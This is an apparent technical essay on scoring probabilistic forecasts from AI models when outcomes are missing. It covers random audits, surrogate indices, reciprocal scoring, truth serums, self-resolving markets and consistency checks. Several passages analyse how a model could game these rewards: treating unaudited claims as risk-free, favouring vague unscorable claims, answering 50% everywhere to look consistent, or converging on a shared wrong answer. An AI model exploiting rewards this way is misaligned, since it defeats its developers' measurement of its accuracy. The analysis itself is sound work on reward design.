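Investigating 100 rumours picked from all 1,000 and ignoring the existing labels would leave a margin of about 9 points. The 320 labels are still useful if the developer doesn't treat them as representative. The audit also tests whether labels are missing at random. If they were, about 56 of the 100 audited rumours should have been true.

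To train on the results, the developer counts each audited rumour 6.8 times, because it represents 6.8 unresolved ones. With these weights, the model learns to answer 30%. Adding the 100 new labels to the old 320 unweighted would give 47%. Weighting failed earlier because the chance of a label depended on whether a rumour was true, but the developer sets the chance of an audit, so it doesn't depend on that.

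The sample has to be random. If a model's own scores decide which claims investigators check, its mistakes can go unchecked and stay out of the training data. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a decision-maker who repeatedly retrains a model but sees outcomes only for cases the model scored above a threshold. Training on those cases alone can produce a model arbitrarily far from the one the process should settle on. A developer can still audit some kinds of claims more often, as long as every claim has a known chance of selection and the weights account for that chance.

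Audits can take a lot of time. In an earlier study, an expert needed 13 minutes to check each forecasting question, so checking 100 would take about 22 hours. Secret takeover talks would be much harder to investigate, and some might remain uncertain. Suppose investigators settle only 80 of 100 cases and find 14 true. The estimate for all rumours is then 28% if none of the other 20 is true and 41% if all of them are. Sampling error widens this range somewhat, but the range is still far narrower than 18% to 86%. Dropping the 20 unsettled cases would reintroduce the selection that the audit was meant to remove.

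### How audits change incentives

When developers score a model only on claims that resolve, it isn't penalized for giving a bad probability to a claim that never will. Random audits change this. Suppose the model tells the person who wants to open a café that most shops on the street have leases ending within two years. An investigator could find out by asking the shopkeepers, but normally nobody would. If the model correctly gives the claim an 80% chance, its average reward would be 0.84 under the rule that sets the reward at 1 minus the Brier score. Without audits, its reward for the claim would be zero.

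If the developer audits one in ten unresolved claims and multiplies the reward for those by ten, the average reward is again 0.84. The reward then no longer favors claims that resolve by themselves. The same correction works for a rule that uses the Brier score as a penalty, under which unresolved claims otherwise go unpenalized. The rewards become noisier because most unresolved claims get zero and a few get a large score, so training may need more examples. The Brier penalty adds less noise because it multiplies smaller numbers.

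The developer must choose the claims to audit after the model has made them, and the model must not be able to predict the choice. If investigators always skip claims about private companies, for example, a model could learn to treat those claims as risk-free.

Audits work best for claims that already have an answer nobody has checked. They can sometimes also label a voided question, for instance by finding the facts elsewhere after its official data source has disappeared. But an audit this year can't show how high rents near the new station will be in five years, and survival methods can use only the time that has already passed. Audits also can't label vague claims, or conditional claims whose condition was never met.

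Partial auditing can even make vague claims more attractive. Under a rule that uses the Brier score as the penalty and enters zero for missing labels, the claim about the shops' leases gets no penalty if nobody checks it. With the audits, its average penalty is 0.16. "The station will change the character of the area" still gets no penalty, because an auditor can't label it. A developer who introduces audits under this rule therefore also needs to stop treating a missing label as a perfect score.

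## Can a claim be scored before, or without, resolution?

Even with audits, some claims don't get a label in time for training. To train on them, a developer needs a proxy score, which is a reward given before or without resolution in the belief that it tracks the truth. The proxy could be an early sign of the outcome, the opinion of other forecasters, or a test of whether a model's probabilities contradict each other.

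### Early indicators

Medical researchers often measure an early outcome, called a surrogate, in place of a late one. A cancer trial may record whether tumours shrink instead of waiting to see how long patients live. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice stated a condition under which this is safe: among patients with the same surrogate result, knowing who got the treatment must not help predict the final outcome. A drug that prolongs life only by shrinking tumours meets this condition, but one that also damages the heart does not, because a treated and an untreated patient with equally small tumours then have different prospects.

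A single surrogate rarely captures everything a treatment does, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine many. They fit a model that predicts the final outcome from the early ones, using a data set that contains both. They then apply the model to the people in a new experiment, for whom only the early outcomes exist so far. The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the average predictions for treated and untreated people. Besides Prentice's condition, the method requires the relationship between the early outcomes and the final one to be the same in both data sets.

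Their test case was a job programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, which began in the 1980s. Over nine years it raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside the later Riverside results, fitted their model to 13,725 people at three other sites, and estimated the nine-year effect from the first few quarters:

| Quarters of Riverside data | Surrogate index | Assuming the effect so far will last |
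|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 3 | 4.2 points | 10.4 points |
| 6 | 6.1 points | 11.7 points |
| 12 | 6.5 points | 10.8 points |

Six quarters were enough to come close, while the simple method overshot because the effect faded. Nobody could have known in advance that six quarters would be enough and one would not. Athey and colleagues could test Prentice's condition only because they had all nine years of results. When one data set lacks the final outcome and the other lacks the treatment, the condition cannot be tested. Without assuming it, the six-quarter data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

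A developer could score forecasts in a similar way. Take the claim that rents around the new station will be at least 20% higher in five years. Suppose that in past projects this happened in 60% of the areas where rents had already risen after one year, and in 10% of the others. After a year, the developer scores the model's probability against 60% or 10% instead of waiting to score it against 1 or 0. A model that sees an even chance of an early rise gets the best expected Brier score by reporting

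0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%.

This is the right answer if the first year's rents capture all the model's evidence about the fifth. Suppose the model also has good evidence that the railway company will abandon the station in year three, so that the true chance is 10% whatever happens in year one. The report with the best expected score is still 35%. Prentice's condition fails here, with the model's evidence in place of the treatment, and the score rewards the model for ignoring its evidence about the later years.

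### When the early sign misleads

In the 1980s doctors gave flecainide to patients with irregular heart rhythms. Many patients have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested whether suppressing them would prevent sudden death. It gave flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, to 755 patients and a placebo to 743. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the researchers stopped after an average of ten months because patients on the drugs had 2.5 times the risk of dying. The drugs did suppress the extra heartbeats, which were the surrogate, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. But they also made other rhythm disturbances more lethal, which a count of extra heartbeats did not capture. A model rewarded on those counts would have learned to predict that the drugs save lives.

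*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) tested the surrogate index, which estimates long-term effects from early outcomes, on nine randomised trials in poorer countries. The trials included cash grants in Uganda and deworming in Kenya, and had 5 to 20 years of follow-up. On average the estimates were little more than half the true effect, probably because the surveys missed some of the ways the programmes helped. The size of the error did not depend on how accurately the early outcomes predicted the late ones, so a developer can't rely on a proxy just because it predicts well.

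The model can also overestimate a new programme's effect if the people in the older data went on to receive further help. As *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes, the model attributes gains from the later help to their early progress. Two recent methods are meant to account for such failures. Fan, Manzanares and colleagues (2026), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach*, work out which long-term effects remain possible when Prentice's condition may not hold. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, correct for hidden factors by using measured variables that reflect them.

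### Predicting other forecasters

Some claims have no early sign. If a government never imposes a mask mandate, nobody can count the lives it would have saved. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes scoring such forecasts against other forecasts. An organiser recruits people with strong track records, divides them into two teams that do not communicate, and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If a forecaster expects the other team to be careful, honest and about as well informed, their best guess at its median is their own best estimate of the truth.

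Because the score does not depend on events, a conditional claim can be scored even if its condition never occurs. The organiser can also ask about the effect of a policy. Ordinary conditional questions do not isolate this effect, as the example of interest rates and unemployment showed, so Karger and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that the government acted immediately and everything else stayed the same.

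The weakness is that forecasters can agree on something false. Suppose two models each give a probability to the takeover rumours from the earlier example, of which 30% are true, and each earns 1 minus the squared difference between their answers. The first model's reward is:

| | Second model answers 56% | Second model answers 30% |
|---|---|---|
| First model answers 56% | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| First model answers 30% | 0.93 | 1.00 |

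Two models trained on the same resolved rumours would both start at 56%. They would get the maximum reward by staying there, and the first to move to the right answer would lose reward.

Karger and colleagues describe a version of this problem in which the error comes from laziness. Three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win only if all three give the same number. They could agree on zero without any work, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after serious modelling. Once they agree, none of them gains by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious work, only agreement on 500 million is stable. However, this solution works because the prize requires all three to agree. In the tournaments that Karger and colleagues recommend, the prize depends on the other team's median, which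 one diligent member of a large team hardly moves, so the organiser has to choose teams in which most members are diligent.

Forecasters also have a reason to leave out evidence that the other team probably lacks, such as an untranslated article. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. That chance could be much higher if their searches aren't independent. For example, fifty copies of one language model with the same search tool would tend to miss the same article.

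The best test of the method used questions that did resolve. In early June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases. One group competed for a prize based on the outcomes, and another for a prize based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", people who had excelled in an earlier tournament. A control group had no incentive to be accurate. Errors were measured in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower numbers are better. The median was −0.53 for people scored on outcomes, −0.52 for those scored against the panel and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which also used the forecasters' stated ranges, people scored on outcomes did slightly better than those scored against the panel, and the difference was statistically significant.

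This is good evidence that people work as hard to predict a trusted panel as to predict events. It is weaker evidence for scoring claims that never resolve, because the 17 superforecasters on the panel were competing for a prize based on the outcomes, and nobody can offer such a prize on an unresolvable question. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock still recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range questions about threats to humanity, where the alternative is usually no score.

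### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Reciprocal scoring is a form of peer prediction, a family of methods that score a report by comparing it with other people's reports. Simple versions discourage people from stating views they believe are unusual. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a method that removes this pressure. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of respondents will give each answer. An answer earns the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares. A second score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

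Suppose an organiser asks historians whether a war began mainly because one government misread another. If 30% say yes and on average they predicted that 20% would, each yes scores ln(30/20) = 0.41 and each no scores ln(70/80) = −0.13. Yes scores higher, despite being the minority answer, because it was more common than predicted. Respondents do best by answering honestly because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. A historian who believes the answer is yes therefore expects more yes answers than one who believes it is no. The argument requires many respondents who start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned.

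Karger and colleagues cite research in which the truth serum made answers to online surveys more honest, but honest answers can still be wrong. If historians share a mistaken view because they all relied on the same forged telegram, the truth serum will elicit that view without correcting it. Another problem with using it as a training reward is that a language model's answer to a prompt may not reflect a settled opinion that the score could elicit.

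### Letting the last forecaster stand in for the outcome

In reciprocal scoring, the people who provide the standard may know no more than those they judge. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, arrange for them to know more. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier report and add a probability of their own. After each report the market closes with a small probability α, for example 1%. The final report, r, then takes the place of the outcome, and a forecaster who moved the market's probability from p to q receives

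r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

A forecaster who raised the market's probability from 40% to 60% gains 0.16 if the market closes at 70% and loses 0.16 if it closes at 30%. The last k forecasters receive a flat fee instead.

The final report can stand in for the outcome because the last forecaster has seen all the earlier reports and can work out the evidence behind them. People can't predict which way new evidence will move their beliefs, because if they could, they would have changed those beliefs already. For the same reason, if everyone reports truthfully, a forecaster who believes 60% expects the final report to average 60%. The payment is linear in the final report, r, so only this average matters, and the forecaster's best report is the same as under an ordinary logarithmic score.

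A forecaster near the end could exploit the rule, however. Payments are higher when the market ends close to certainty, so a forecaster could gain by exaggerating and shifting the last forecaster's report in the same direction. Independent evidence from later forecasters dilutes this influence, so only people at least k places from the end receive a score. Srinivasan and colleagues give a formula for a k that is large enough. If each forecaster has a private clue that is right 90% of the time, 11 later forecasters are enough to keep the influence on the expected final report below one percentage point. If the clues are right 70% of the time, the formula gives 45.

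If the closing time were fixed, the last k forecasters would know they were getting the flat fee whatever they reported. Random closing gives every forecaster a chance of being scored. If k is 45 and the market lasts for 95 forecasters on average, each has a 62% chance of being paid according to their report and otherwise gets the flat fee.

Unlike the two models in the payoff table, forecasters who all repeat the same number earn nothing, because none of them improves on the previous report. This makes repetition less attractive than honest reporting, although it is still an equilibrium. The proof that honest reporting is also an equilibrium assumes that forecasters are fully rational, start from the same beliefs and have clues that are independent given the truth. Models trained on the same resolved claims badly violate the last assumption. If they all start at 56% for a takeover rumour,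 the last one will receive a long list of reports that share the same bias.

Srinivasan and colleagues leave testing to future work. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took so long that the organisers settled the market at its final prices, which were right for 75% of the findings. But the traders had expected real outcomes to decide their payments, so their accuracy is only weak evidence of how accurate traders would be if they knew that no outcome would come. The review argues that without an outcome, an ordinary market that pays out at its own final price is a bubble. Srinivasan and colleagues' random closing and flat fee are meant to prevent this, but forecasters still have to believe that later forecasters will be honest.

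### Checking for contradictions

A model's probabilities can also contradict each other, which anyone can check without an outcome or a second forecaster. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that the council will approve the station's budget, a 40% chance that the station will open on time if it does, and a 35% chance that both will happen. The last figure should be 50% × 40% = 20%. If the model had to trade at these prices, with contracts that pay $1, someone could make a certain profit from it. The trader sells the model a contract on both events for 35 cents and buys from it the called-off bet on an on-time opening, with a refund if the council rejects the budget. The trader also buys four-tenths of a contract on the budget. In cents, this gives:

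| | Budget rejected | Budget approved, station late | Budget approved, station on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the contract on both events at 35 | +35 | +35 | −65 |
| Buy the called-off bet at 40 | 0 | −40 | +60 |
| Buy 0.4 of the budget contract at 50 | −20 | +20 | +20 |
| Total | +15 | +15 | +15 |

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use the largest guaranteed profit as a measure of inconsistency. Their version limits the profit by moving the price with every trade, and it penalises contradictions near 0% or 100% more heavily. Giving 50% to a claim and 60% to its denial scores 0.01. Giving 89% and 1%, which also miss 100% by ten points, scores 0.06. The researchers wrote groups of related questions for ten kinds of check, asked language models each question separately, and compared the violations with the models' Brier scores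 on questions that had resolved. A correlation of 1 would mean that inconsistency tracked inaccuracy perfectly:

| Measure | Questions from Metaculus and Manifold | Questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities, as in the station example | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| A claim and its denial | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU, a set of exam questions | 0.55 | 0.38 |

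The check on conditional probabilities did remarkably well. The combined score did only slightly better than the exam, which doesn't test forecasting, though a second way of measuring violations raised the combined score's correlations to 0.85 and 0.66. Better models tend to do better on everything, so some of the correlation would appear with almost any hard test. The best check was also picked from ten using a limited set of models, so its result may be partly luck.

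Even if more consistent models tend to be more accurate, removing a model's contradictions may not improve its accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini by generating related questions, finding the consistent probabilities closest to its answers by their profit measure, and using those as its forecasts. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the researchers had used, but not reliably on other checks, and accuracy did not reliably improve.

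Consistency would be easy to exploit as a training reward. A model that answers 50% to everything is consistent about a claim and its denial. The conditional check would catch this model, because it would give 50% to two claims both being true when its other answers imply 50% × 50%, or 25%. But the check would not catch a model that generates one detailed future and gives 100% to everything in it and 0% to everything else. A more realistic example is a model that gives every takeover rumour a 56% chance of being true and a 44% chance of being false, which is perfectly consistent but still 26 points too high. Paleka and colleagues suggest having a second model search for questions on which the first will contradict itself. This would make the checks harder to exploit, but it would not detect an error that is consistent across answers.

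Consistency is therefore more useful for finding faults than for supplying a reward. OpenForesight's developers used it only for testing, whereas Reddy and Karmakar propose training with a proxy, the learned predictor that scores each claim before its outcome is known.

### Testing a proxy on claims that resolved

A predictor like this has to learn what true claims look like from claims that have resolved. Developers would test any other proxy on the same claims, and those are a selected sample. Suppose a panel rates 400 of the 1,000 takeover rumours credible and 600 doubtful. Half of the credible ones and a sixth of the doubtful ones are true, which makes 300 in all. As before, 60% of true rumours resolve and 20% of false ones:

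| Panel's rating | True among resolved rumours | True among all rumours | True among unresolved rumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 75% | 50% | 33% |
| Doubtful | 38% | 17% | 9% |

A developer who checks the panel against the 320 resolved rumours will conclude that "credible" means a 75% probability. That figure would be more than twice as high as it should be if used as a reward for the unresolved rumours. The panel ranks the rumours correctly, but converting its ratings into probabilities this way brings back the bias that the proxy was supposed to avoid.

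Real tests of proxies have the same limitation. The questions in the reciprocal-scoring experiment resolved within four weeks, and those used to validate the consistency checks resolved within a few months. Bernard and colleagues chose their nine trials because researchers had followed the participants for years. If researchers use only a trial's early results to decide whether to continue it, the estimated link between early and late outcomes can still be accurate. If they continue because they hear that participants are still doing well, early gains will seem to last more often than they do.

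If investigators can find the answers, auditing a random sample of unresolved claims would give a fairer test of a proxy. An audit can't settle claims about the main cause of a war, so evidence that a panel's agreement tracks the truth on them would have to come from other kinds of questions.
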